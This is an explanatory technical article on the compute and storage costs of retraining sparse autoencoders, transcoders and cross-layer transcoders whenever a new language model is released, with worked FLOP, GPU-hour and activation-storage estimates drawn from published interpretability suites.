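# The compute cost of retraining sparse autoencoders and transcoders for each new model release

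## Why does each new model need newly trained dictionaries?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that change them step by step. The list for one token at one point in the stack is called an activation. Activations hold what the model has computed about the text so far, but a single number in one rarely means anything to people. Researchers train auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few parts. Many of these parts correspond to something people can name, such as percent symbols or adverbs of frequency. Both tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from its internal workings.

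An SAE or transcoder trained on one model generally does not work on the next one, and developers replace their models often. How much this matters depends on the compute needed to train a new set and on what changed between the two models.

### Activations, layers and sites

Almost all current language models are transformers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the computation as a running vector, one per token, to which every layer adds something. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer changes it in two steps. An attention sublayer fetches information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small conventional neural network) then works on each token by itself. With $x$ for the residual stream of one token:

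$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{in}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{in}}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Both steps only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers.

A site is one place in one layer where researchers record activations. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, using three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. The smallest model they covered has 26 layers and therefore 78 sites (26 × 3).

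### How a dictionary works

A model seems to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, and the usual explanation is that it smears each concept across many of them. Researchers call this superposition. On this view concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and an SAE is a way to find such directions without anyone listing the concepts beforehand. It has an encoder and a decoder:

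$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each latent, a latent being one hidden unit of the SAE together with the direction that it writes. Multiplying the activation $x$ by this matrix gives every latent a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that latent's direction and adds up the results, which should come out close to the original $x$. (Many papers say "feature" where this text says "latent".) Training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss small:

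$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Without a penalty like this, a wide enough SAE could copy its input using thousands of latents at once, and researchers would learn nothing from it.

SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and is trained with a penalty on the size of the remaining scores, so that few stay active. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest scores for each token and drops the rest. A JumpReLU SAE, the type in Gemma Scope, drops every score below a threshold learned separately for each latent.

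An SAE's width is its number of latents, its expansion factor is that width divided by the length of the activation vector, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The Qwen Team (2026) published SAEs for seven Qwen models in *Qwen-Scope*. The smallest of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, has activation vectors of 2,048 numbers. Its SAEs have a width of 32,768, so the expansion factor is 16, and in one version the L0 is 50. For each token, the encoder computes 32,768 scores and keeps 50 of them, about 0.15% (arithmetic: 50 ÷ 32,768). The encoder and decoder matrices together hold about 134 million weights (arithmetic: 2 × 2,048 × 32,768). Each SAE is small by current standards, but the Qwen Team trained one for each of the 28 layers at two sparsity levels. These 56 SAEs have about 7.5 billion weights (arithmetic: 56 × 134 million), more than four times as many as Qwen3-1.7B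 itself.

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. The error term becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. An SAE shows which directions are present at a site, whereas a transcoder approximates the sublayer's computation. This helps researchers trace how one latent influences another in a later layer. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct influence is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the transcoder weights.

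Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use a further variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its latents read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the latent activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. A CLT produces simpler diagrams but needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers, including each layer paired with itself. For the 17 MLP layers of Anthropic's small research model, a CLT needs 153 decoder matrices (17 × 18 ÷ 2), while ordinary transcoders need 17.

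SAEs, transcoders and CLTs are all dictionaries because each provides a fixed set of directions for describing activations. A suite is a set of dictionaries that covers many layers, sites, widths and sparsity levels for one model or model family.

### Why a dictionary fits only one model

Sometimes an old dictionary cannot run on a new model because the two models' activations differ in size. Gemma 1 2B has activations of 2,048 numbers and Gemma 2 2B has activations of 2,304, so an encoder matrix made for one cannot multiply the vectors of the other. The problem is harder to notice when the sizes match. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B both have activations of 2,048 numbers, so an SAE from the older model would run on the newer one without an error message, but there is no reason to expect the output to mean anything.

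A new model needs new dictionaries because its residual stream can use different coordinates, even if it computes the same function as the old model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that every sublayer reads from and writes to the stream through weight matrices. For any invertible matrix $R$, we can multiply $R$ into every matrix that writes to the stream and $R^{-1}$ into every matrix that reads from it. The stream then carries $Rx$ instead of $x$, but the changes cancel and the model computes the same function. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random rotations on a transformer whose normalisation step they had simplified to treat all coordinates alike. The test loss rose only slightly from its baseline of about 3.02. An SAE trained before the rotation would still be useless after it, because its encoder would compute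 $W_{\text{enc}}Rx$ instead of $W_{\text{enc}}x$.

A new training run starts from new random weights, and nothing in it ties the coordinates to those of an earlier model. Trained transformers do favour some coordinates in practice. A few take extreme values, which Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute to Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. But this tendency does not determine which direction represents which concept, and a dictionary needs a direction for each of tens of thousands of concepts.

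Different models still have some structure in common. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired latents from different models by how similarly they respond to the same text, then compared the geometry of the two sets with measures that ignore rotation. The sets were much more alike than random pairings. The comparison excluded pairs that fire on punctuation or padding and pairs without a shared keyword, so the finding covers only a selected part of each dictionary. Still, it suggests that the models represent related concepts in related arrangements, and that the old dictionary lacks a way to map the new model's activations to it. Two 2026 papers, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues) and *One Adapter Pair per Model*, try to provide such a mapping. Each proposes a single dictionary for several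 models, though every new model still needs some training of its own to connect to it. Both papers treat a separate dictionary for each model as the normal practice.

Retraining also fails to reproduce the same latents, even when the model stays fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and its decoder vector matched the same counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only about 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that the latents that recur across seeds account for most of the reconstruction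 and prediction performance, and that the others often divide the same low-dimensional region in different ways. So the loss from a change of seed is probably smaller than the 30% suggests. It still affects anyone who has labelled a particular latent and built something on it, because the label applies only to the SAE from that training run.

### Three kinds of release

Developers use the word "release" for events that differ a great deal from a dictionary's point of view.

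Retraining dictionaries takes the most compute when the new model comes from a new pretraining run. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a network starts with random weights and learns to predict text from a huge corpus, so the points above about coordinates apply in full. When Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, its interpretability team kept most of its method for training dictionaries but started the dictionary weights afresh. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports random starting values for the single-layer dictionaries of the Gemma 3 base models.

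New post-training on an old base model is less disruptive to existing dictionaries than a new base model. The developer trains the pretrained model further, for instance on conversations, so that it follows instructions. The weights start where the base model left them, the vectors keep their length, and there is no particular reason for the coordinates to change, so an old dictionary may still work or need only slight adjustment. McDougall and colleagues made their dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models by fine-tuning the base models' dictionaries on chat data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models rather than the base models, on the grounds that the instruction-tuned models are closer to what people actually use.

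A change in architecture nearly always comes with a new pretraining run, and it can also change the design of the dictionaries. Some Qwen models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. The Qwen Team published SAEs for these models with an expansion factor of 64 as well as 16, to capture finer detail. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP reads $x_{\text{in}}$ instead of the $x_{\text{mid}}$ it would read in most transformers, and a transcoder has to take $x_{\text{in}}$ as its input too. Anthropic's research model has no MLP in its first layer, so a transcoder can't be trained for that layer.

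Retraining is therefore almost certainly necessary after a new pretraining run, but may be unnecessary after light post-training. Outsiders cannot always tell from a version number which kind of training a new model had.

### What re-validation involves

*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that answered an English prompt with stray Chinese mixed in. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text (number 6159), and suppressing it removed the mixing. That number doesn't identify anything in the next model, so if a developer relies on this finding, someone has to check whether the new model has a comparable latent and whether suppressing it has the same effect. Re-validation means checking, on a new model, that an interpretability method and the findings made with it still hold.

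Validating a dictionary includes checks on the dictionary and experiments on the model. Two common checks are explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces, and delta LM loss, the rise in the model's prediction error when the dictionary's output replaces the true activations. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may reach the right output by a different mechanism from the model's, so they perturb the model along a latent's direction and check whether the effects match their diagram. The effects mostly matched, with some deviations. That result applies to the models they tested, so a successor needs its own experiments.

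Checking a dictionary's fidelity takes little compute once the dictionary exists. Lieberum and colleagues computed their fidelity measures on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, roughly 1,900 to 7,600 times as many. Token counts are only a rough guide to compute, and they leave out the hours people spend on labels and experiments, but training the dictionaries plainly takes far more compute than checking them.

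Probes and steering vectors take only modest work to redo for a new model. A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations, and a steering vector is a direction added to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. Each needs examples of only the property in question. McDougall and colleagues say that comprehensive SAE suites remain costly compared with both. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that CLTs have a significant up-front cost but argue that later use justifies it. That argument is reasonable for a model that people study for years, but weaker for one that a new release soon replaces.

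The best-known published figure for the compute needed to train a suite of dictionaries is hard to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute behind Gemma Scope at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. But Gemma Scope was built to interpret Gemma 2, and the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't show whether the suite added a hundredth or a third to the compute used to train Gemma 2 itself. A developer with a release date needs to know what share of a model's own training compute a new suite takes, and how long the suite takes to train.

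## What determines the compute needed to train a dictionary?

Training a dictionary takes about six FLOP per weight per training token, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. Compute therefore grows with the dictionary's width and the number of training tokens, and a suite repeats the run for every layer, site and sparsity level. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) follow the same rule but take much more compute because they have far more weights.

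### Counting one training step

An SAE with $M$ latents that reads activations of length $n$ has about $2nM$ weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder.

In the forward pass, each latent's score takes $n$ multiplications and about $n$ additions, so the encoder uses $2nM$ FLOP per token. The decoder uses another $2nM$ if the program doesn't skip the latents that are zero. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This takes two more products of the same size for each matrix, one to compute the gradient for its weights and one to compute the gradient for its input.

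$$\underbrace{2nM}_{\text{encode}} + \underbrace{2nM}_{\text{decode}} + \underbrace{4 \times 2nM}_{\text{backward pass}} = 12nM \text{ FLOP per token}$$

Dividing by the $2nM$ weights gives six FLOP per weight, the same factor used in estimates of pretraining compute. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transformer design, applies this convention to whole language models and estimates training compute as three times that of the forward pass.

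The count is slightly too high. One of the six products computes the gradient with respect to the activation, which isn't trained. Lieberum and colleagues do need this gradient in a limited way, because they subtract a trainable bias from the activation before encoding it. But *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) avoids almost all of this computation by summing over the batch before multiplying. An efficient implementation could therefore use about $10nM$. The count also leaves out some small operations, such as the optimiser's weight update. That update adds only a dozen or so operations per weight per batch, which is negligible next to the 24,576 FLOP per weight that the six products take for a batch of 4,096 tokens (6 × 4,096).

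### A worked example on Gemma 2 9B

Gemma 2 9B has activations of 3,584 numbers, and many of its Gemma Scope SAEs have 131,072 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. These sizes are published, and the compute follows by arithmetic:

$$12 \times 3{,}584 \times 131{,}072 \approx 5.6 \times 10^{9} \text{ FLOP per token}$$

$$5.6 \times 10^{9} \times 8 \times 10^{9} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP per SAE}$$

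The $12nM$ rule is consistent with a timing reported by Lieberum and colleagues. They processed one batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE of this width in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google accelerator, and put the utilisation at about 50.8%. Utilisation is the FLOP that the training step needs, divided by the FLOP the chips could do in the same time at full speed. By the rule, the batch needs 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, which works out to 64 trillion FLOP per second (64 TFLOP/s) on each chip. At 50.8% utilisation, that implies a peak of about 126 TFLOP/s per chip, within 3% of the 123 in Google's specification.

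The timing example omits the model's name, but the model is almost certainly Gemma 2 9B. If it were Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, the implied peak would be only 81 TFLOP/s.

The agreement shows that Lieberum and colleagues count FLOP in nearly the same way, but not that the chips performed every counted operation, since utilisation is itself a calculated figure. The calculated chip time depends only on the 45 milliseconds per batch. At that speed, eight billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, take 24.4 hours on eight chips, which is about 195 chip-hours.

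Newer hardware needs fewer GPU-hours, though the number depends heavily on utilisation. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on language models for Turkish law, gives the peak of an Nvidia H100 as 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format. At 50% of that peak, the same SAE would take about 25 H100-hours (4.5 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 3,600). But the Mecellem runs, which continued the training of Qwen3-1.7B on hundreds of GPUs, had a median utilisation of about 20%, at which the SAE would need about 62 H100-hours. FLOP counts are therefore easier to compare across papers than GPU-hours, even though a developer ultimately pays for the hours.

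### Width, tokens and the number of runs

Wider SAEs need more compute per token, and Lieberum and colleagues also trained them on more tokens. The table shows this for three of their widths on Gemma 2 9B. The widths and token counts are published, and the other two columns are calculated.

| Latents | Training tokens | FLOP per token | FLOP per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 7.0 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
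| 131,072 | 8 billion | 5.6 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10²⁰ |

The widest SAE takes 256 times as much compute to train as the narrowest, because it has 64 times as many latents and is trained on four times as much text.

Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens SAEs train on before their error stops improving, and found that the number grows roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $M$ is the number of latents. Since the compute per token also grows with $M$, the compute to reach this point grows as $M^{1.6}$ or a little faster, so doubling the width roughly triples it ($2^{1.6} \approx 3.0$). By this rule, an SAE with 64 times as many latents needs 12 to 15 times as many tokens, but Gemma Scope's widest SAEs got only four times as many as its narrow ones. The widest SAEs may therefore have stopped further from their best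 possible error, though this is a guess because the exponents come from other models and a different type of SAE. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations and also stopped early, for lack of compute. The token count thus depends partly on how much compute a developer chooses to spend, and one short of time can train on fewer tokens and accept a worse dictionary.

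The last multiplier is the number of runs. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites each, so training one SAE per site takes 126 runs. At a width of 131,072, these take about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in total (126 × 4.5 × 10¹⁹, ignoring that attention outputs can have a slightly different length). Each sparsity level also needs its own run, because the sparsity penalty changes what the SAE learns. A dense training step takes the same compute whether 10 latents are active or 150. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs if those that differ only in sparsity are counted once, and over 2,000 in total, which is about five runs for each.

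### The model's own forward pass

A dictionary trains on activations, which are produced by running the language model. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For Gemma 2 9B that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token (2 × 9 billion), around three times what the 131,072-latent SAE needs for its whole training step. How much compute this adds per dictionary depends on how many dictionaries share the pass.

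*Group-SAE* (2024) gives the total compute for a model with $L$ layers as $A + LT$, where $A$ is the compute to generate the activations once and $T$ is the compute to train one SAE. $A$ is counted only once because a single pass through the model produces the activations of every layer. Training 126 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B takes 7.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and the pass through the model adds 1.8 × 10¹⁰, or about 2.5% of the total. With five sparsity levels per site, the pass's share falls to about 0.5%.

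If each SAE needs its own full pass, running the model accounts for about 76% of the compute (1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.56)). Stopping the pass at the layer the SAE needs saves about half of the model's compute on average, but the model's share is still over 60%. Together, the 126 runs would use more compute on Gemma 2 than on the SAEs.

The model's share of the compute is also higher for small dictionaries. With 16,384 latents at each of the 126 sites, even a single shared pass makes up about 17% of the total (our calculation).

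*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the high-compute case. It trains one SAE on activations from several layers, using for each token the layer that mattered most to the model's prediction. Finding that layer requires running the model forward and backward on every batch. Training an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct took 7.91 hours on one Nvidia A800 for about 100 million tokens. By the counting rules above, the SAE needs about 0.4 billion FLOP per token and the language model's two passes need about 5 billion, so the language model takes over 90% of the compute. At the measured speed, the 8 billion tokens in the Gemma Scope example would take 26 days on that GPU. Zeng and colleagues point out that their method needs only one SAE, whereas training a separate SAE for every layer takes more runs as models get deeper, which is a fair argument if one dictionary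 is enough for the purpose.

A developer can share a pass between dictionaries either by training them all at the same time on one stream of activations or by saving the activations to disk and training later. Lieberum and colleagues saved them because they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and because they wanted to be free to retrain SAEs with different settings. They add that generating activations on the fly would look better if the exact settings were known in advance. A team that reuses its earlier training settings on a new model is closer to that situation than Lieberum and colleagues were.

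### Sparse kernels

Most of the $12nM$ is multiplication by zero. If 100 of 131,072 latents are active on a token, the decoder needs only 100 of its 131,072 directions, but a dense matrix multiplication goes through them all. Gao and colleagues wrote special GPU programs, called sparse kernels, that touch only the active latents. This is how they change each of the six products:

| Operation | Dense FLOP per token | With sparse kernels |
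|---|---|---|
| Encoder scores all latents | $2nM$ | stays dense |
| Decoder rebuilds the activation | $2nM$ | active latents only |
| Gradient for the decoder weights | $2nM$ | active latents only |
| Gradient for the latents | $2nM$ | active latents only |
| Gradient for the encoder weights | $2nM$ | active latents only |
| Gradient for the bias before the encoder | $2nM$ | once per batch |

The first product, the encoder's forward pass, stays dense because finding the active latents requires computing every latent's score. The other five take almost no compute when few latents are active, so the saving approaches a factor of six. Gao and colleagues give the same limit and report that the encoder's forward pass takes up much of the compute in practice. For the Gemma 2 9B example, sparse kernels would lower the floor from 4.5 × 10¹⁹ to about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per SAE (4.5 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6).

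When dictionaries take less compute to train, the model's forward pass makes up a larger share of the total. With 126 SAEs sharing one pass, that share rises from 2.5% to about 13% at the sparse limit (calculated).

Sparse kernels suit TopK dictionaries best, because inactive latents play almost no part in their training. Ameisen and colleagues note that the usual way to train JumpReLU thresholds also sends gradients to some inactive latents, and that a sparse kernel would drop those gradients. They thought it plausible that this doesn't matter but hadn't tried it. McDougall and colleagues later used sparse kernels for their multi-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, a suite built around JumpReLU, so the problem seems manageable.

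### Single-layer transcoders

A transcoder for one layer has as many weights as an SAE of the same width, so it needs the same $12nM$ FLOP per token. However, it needs two recorded vectors per token instead of one.

The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 also have a skip connection, a matrix that maps the input directly to the output, so the latents only have to account for what this linear map misses. The matrix adds $n^2$ weights. At the Gemma 2 9B sizes, that works out to about 13 million weights on top of 940 million, or 1.4%, which is small enough to leave out of a compute estimate.

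Published runs still differ widely in compute, mostly because of their token counts and widths. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B with activations of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 latents. The transcoders were trained for four epochs on a set of 10 billion tokens. If each epoch covers the whole set, one layer takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP (12 × 4,096 × 131,072 × 40 billion), or about 145 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. This is nearly six times as much compute as the Gemma Scope SAE of the same width.

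*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that most of its single-layer TopK transcoders took about three hours to train on one Nvidia H200. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so assuming 50% utilisation, this works out to about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per transcoder, roughly an eighth of the compute in the Gemma Scope example.

The same paper also reports compute used before the final runs, which few papers do. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 H200-hours, while the runs and sweeps on a single layer of that model took about 300. Sweeps for JumpReLU transcoders took another 225 to 350. Because the paper compared methods, it needed more trial runs than a team with a settled recipe would. Still, $12nM$ counts only one successful run, and real projects have others. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports about 800 Nvidia B200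 GPU-hours for transcoder training and debugging combined.

### Cross-layer transcoders

CLTs break the pattern because their decoder weights grow much faster than their encoder weights. Suppose a model has $L$ layers and the CLT has $M$ latents in each. There are $L$ encoder matrices and, counting every pair of layers and each layer with itself, $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. Every matrix has $nM$ weights:

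$$nM\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right) = \frac{nM\,L(L+3)}{2}$$

Separate transcoders for the same layers would have $2nML$ weights. The CLT has $(L+3)/4$ times as many, and with dense multiplication it needs more FLOP by the same factor. That factor is 7.25 for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 11.25 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. The CLT's total grows with the square of the depth because each additional layer adds its own latents and gives every earlier latent one more layer to write to.

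Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training compute for both models in an appendix to their circuit-tracing paper. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million latents in total, trained on 1 billion tokens, would require 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP (roughly 210 H100-hours at 50% efficiency). For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million latents, trained on 3 billion tokens, would require 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP (roughly 3,844 H100-hours at the same efficiency). The formula above, at six FLOP per weight, gives 4.0 × 10²⁰ and 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 5% more in each case.

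The second estimate is 18 times the first, and depth explains only a small part of the difference. The larger run has 3 times the tokens, 2.5 times the latents, activations 1.56 times as long and, because the model is deeper, about 1.55 times as many weights per latent for the same activation length (arithmetic). Both token counts are modest by Gemma Scope's standards. With 8 billion tokens, the 9B run would take about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP (arithmetic: 6.9 × 10²¹ × 8 ÷ 3). Anthropic's largest runs used about 3 billion tokens for its 18-layer research model and about 16 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

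A comparison at equal numbers of latents is somewhat unfair to CLTs. When a concept persists through several layers, single-layer transcoders need a latent for it in each layer, while a CLT may need only one. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types at equal training compute, without sparse kernels, and found that CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others. A developer with a fixed compute budget would therefore get fewer latents by choosing a CLT, but not necessarily worse results.

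McDougall and colleagues faced the same quadratic growth in Gemma Scope 2. They used a variant of the sparse kernels from Gao and colleagues, which made the effective FLOP grow approximately linearly with the number of layers. This is because the kernels restrict all the decoder work to the active latents, leaving only one dense encoder product per layer (see the table of six products).

Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights in a CLT, which grows with the square of the model's depth. Training has to keep every weight in memory, along with its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights across many devices to make them fit, and shortened training by starting from single-layer weights. Even so, they released CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models, the two smallest of the five. Their multi-layer dictionaries for the other three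 are crosscoders, a related type that reconstructs activations at several layers at once, and each covers only four layers. Memory is probably a large part of the reason. For the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, a CLT with only 16,384 latents per layer would have about 177 billion weights (5,376 × 16,384 × 62 × 65 ÷ 2), more than six times as many as the model itself.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) measured the compute for a training run, which can be compared with Anthropic's estimates. In *CLT-Forge*, they trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. They believe theirs is the first open-source code to train a CLT on a model of this size, and report explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 for their CLTs.

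By the formula, this CLT has about 20 billion weights, and training it takes 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if every product is dense. At 50% utilisation, that would take 21 H100-hours. The actual run took more than six times as long, so its utilisation was below 8%. Utilisation was lower still because the program skipped some of the FLOP counted here.

| Model | Latents in total | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
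| Gemma 2 2B (Ameisen and colleagues) | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰, published estimate | 210, published estimate |
| Gemma 2 9B (Ameisen and colleagues) | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹, published estimate | 3,844, published estimate |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Draye and colleagues) | 1.05 million | 300 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁹, arithmetic, all products dense | 136, from the published run time |

Draye and colleagues also measured when sparse decoding saves time. It requires fetching scattered rows of a matrix, which GPUs do less efficiently than dense multiplication. With an expansion factor of 32, or 65,536 latents per layer, the sparse method was faster only when fewer than about 100 latents were active, which works out to about one in 650. For expansion factors of 16 and 8, the limits were about 50 and 20. Too many latents are active early in training, so the library starts with dense decoding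 and switches later. In the Llama run, the number of active latents fell below 100 about a third of the way through. The saving in FLOP can therefore be much larger than the saving in hours, and developers with wide, very sparse dictionaries benefit most from these kernels.

Anthropic's H100-hour estimates are based on a well-tuned program. At the speed of the Llama run, the CLT for Gemma 2 9B would need about 25,000 H100-hours instead of 3,844 (6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP at 7.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second). Larger clusters and better code would change that number, possibly by a lot, but a team starting from open code today should probably budget several times the published estimate.

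## How much storage do the activations take?

If the developer saves the activations, all the dictionaries in a suite can share one pass through the language model, but the activations take up far more space than the text or the finished dictionaries. Gemma Scope's activations came to about 20 pebibytes (PiB). A pebibyte is 2⁵⁰ bytes, about 13% more than a petabyte.

### Why activations are so much larger than text

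A program can store a token as a single whole number, its position in the model's vocabulary, while the token's activation at one site has thousands of numbers. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and count 2 bytes per token for the text and about 8 KB for the activation, a factor of 4,096. Activations in this model have 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, so the factor is just the vector length. (Two bytes is slightly too few for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which needs 17 bits, but this hardly matters.)

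The total follows from four numbers:

$$\text{storage} = T \times n \times b \times S$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $n$ the vector length, $b$ the bytes per number and $S$ the number of sites. The width and number of the dictionaries don't affect the storage needed, because dictionaries of every width and sparsity level at a site can train on the same saved activations.

Each token's activation at one site of Gemma 2 9B consists of 3,584 numbers, which Lieberum and colleagues stored at 32-bit precision, or 4 bytes each. The activations for 8 billion tokens therefore take up 115 terabytes, or 104 TiB (8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes). An SAE with 131,072 latents takes up 3.8 GB at the same precision, so its training data are about 30,000 times as large.

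The table compares the published totals with those from the formula, assuming all sites in a model have the same vector length. The 2B model has 78 sites and the 9B model has 126, for a total of 204.

| Saved activations | Published, 32-bit | Arithmetic, 32-bit | Arithmetic, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site of Gemma 2 2B, 8 billion tokens | not given | 67 TiB | 34 TiB |
| One site of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens | about 100 TiB | 104 TiB | 52 TiB |
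| All 204 sites, 8 billion tokens | about 17 PiB | 17.9 PiB | 9.0 PiB |
| Everything saved for Gemma Scope | about 20 PiB | about 19 PiB, without spare tokens | about 10 PiB |

Rounding probably explains part of the gap in the third row, since 100 TiB per 9B site would give 17.4 PiB. The last row adds 0.5 PiB for the second 8 billion tokens at the six sites with the widest SAEs, and a combined 0.7 PiB for three sites each on Gemma 2 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B model. Lieberum and colleagues also kept what they call a generous buffer of additional tokens, which could account for much of the rest.

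Storing the activations at 16 bits would have halved these figures. Lieberum and colleagues trained every SAE at 32 bits, but found that running the finished SAEs and the language model at 16 bits made a negligible difference to the results. A paper by He and colleagues cites that test to support using 16-bit activations throughout. Their own suite is better evidence, because they trained all of it at 16 bits and it performed well on the usual measures. Given these results, a developer starting now would need a specific reason to store activations at 32 bits.

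Parameter count doesn't appear in the formula either, so a very large model can need less storage per site than a much smaller one. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes saving the activations of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Three billion tokens took about 33 TB after compression, which works out to 11 KB per token. Lieberum and colleagues used 14 KB per token for a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters, because they stored twice as many bytes per number and didn't report any compression.

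Small experiments don't have a storage problem. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes SAEs trained on about 50 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Those activations would take 230 GB at 16 bits (calculated), which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. Storage becomes a serious problem when a developer wants to save activations for billions of tokens at every site.

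### Saving the activations

Disks also have to supply activations quickly, because an SAE is so shallow that each training step takes little time. Lieberum and colleagues say that training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data takes more than 1 GiB/s of disk reads. Their timing example gives a similar rate, since reading a 56 MiB batch of 4,096 activations every 45 milliseconds works out to 1.2 GiB/s.

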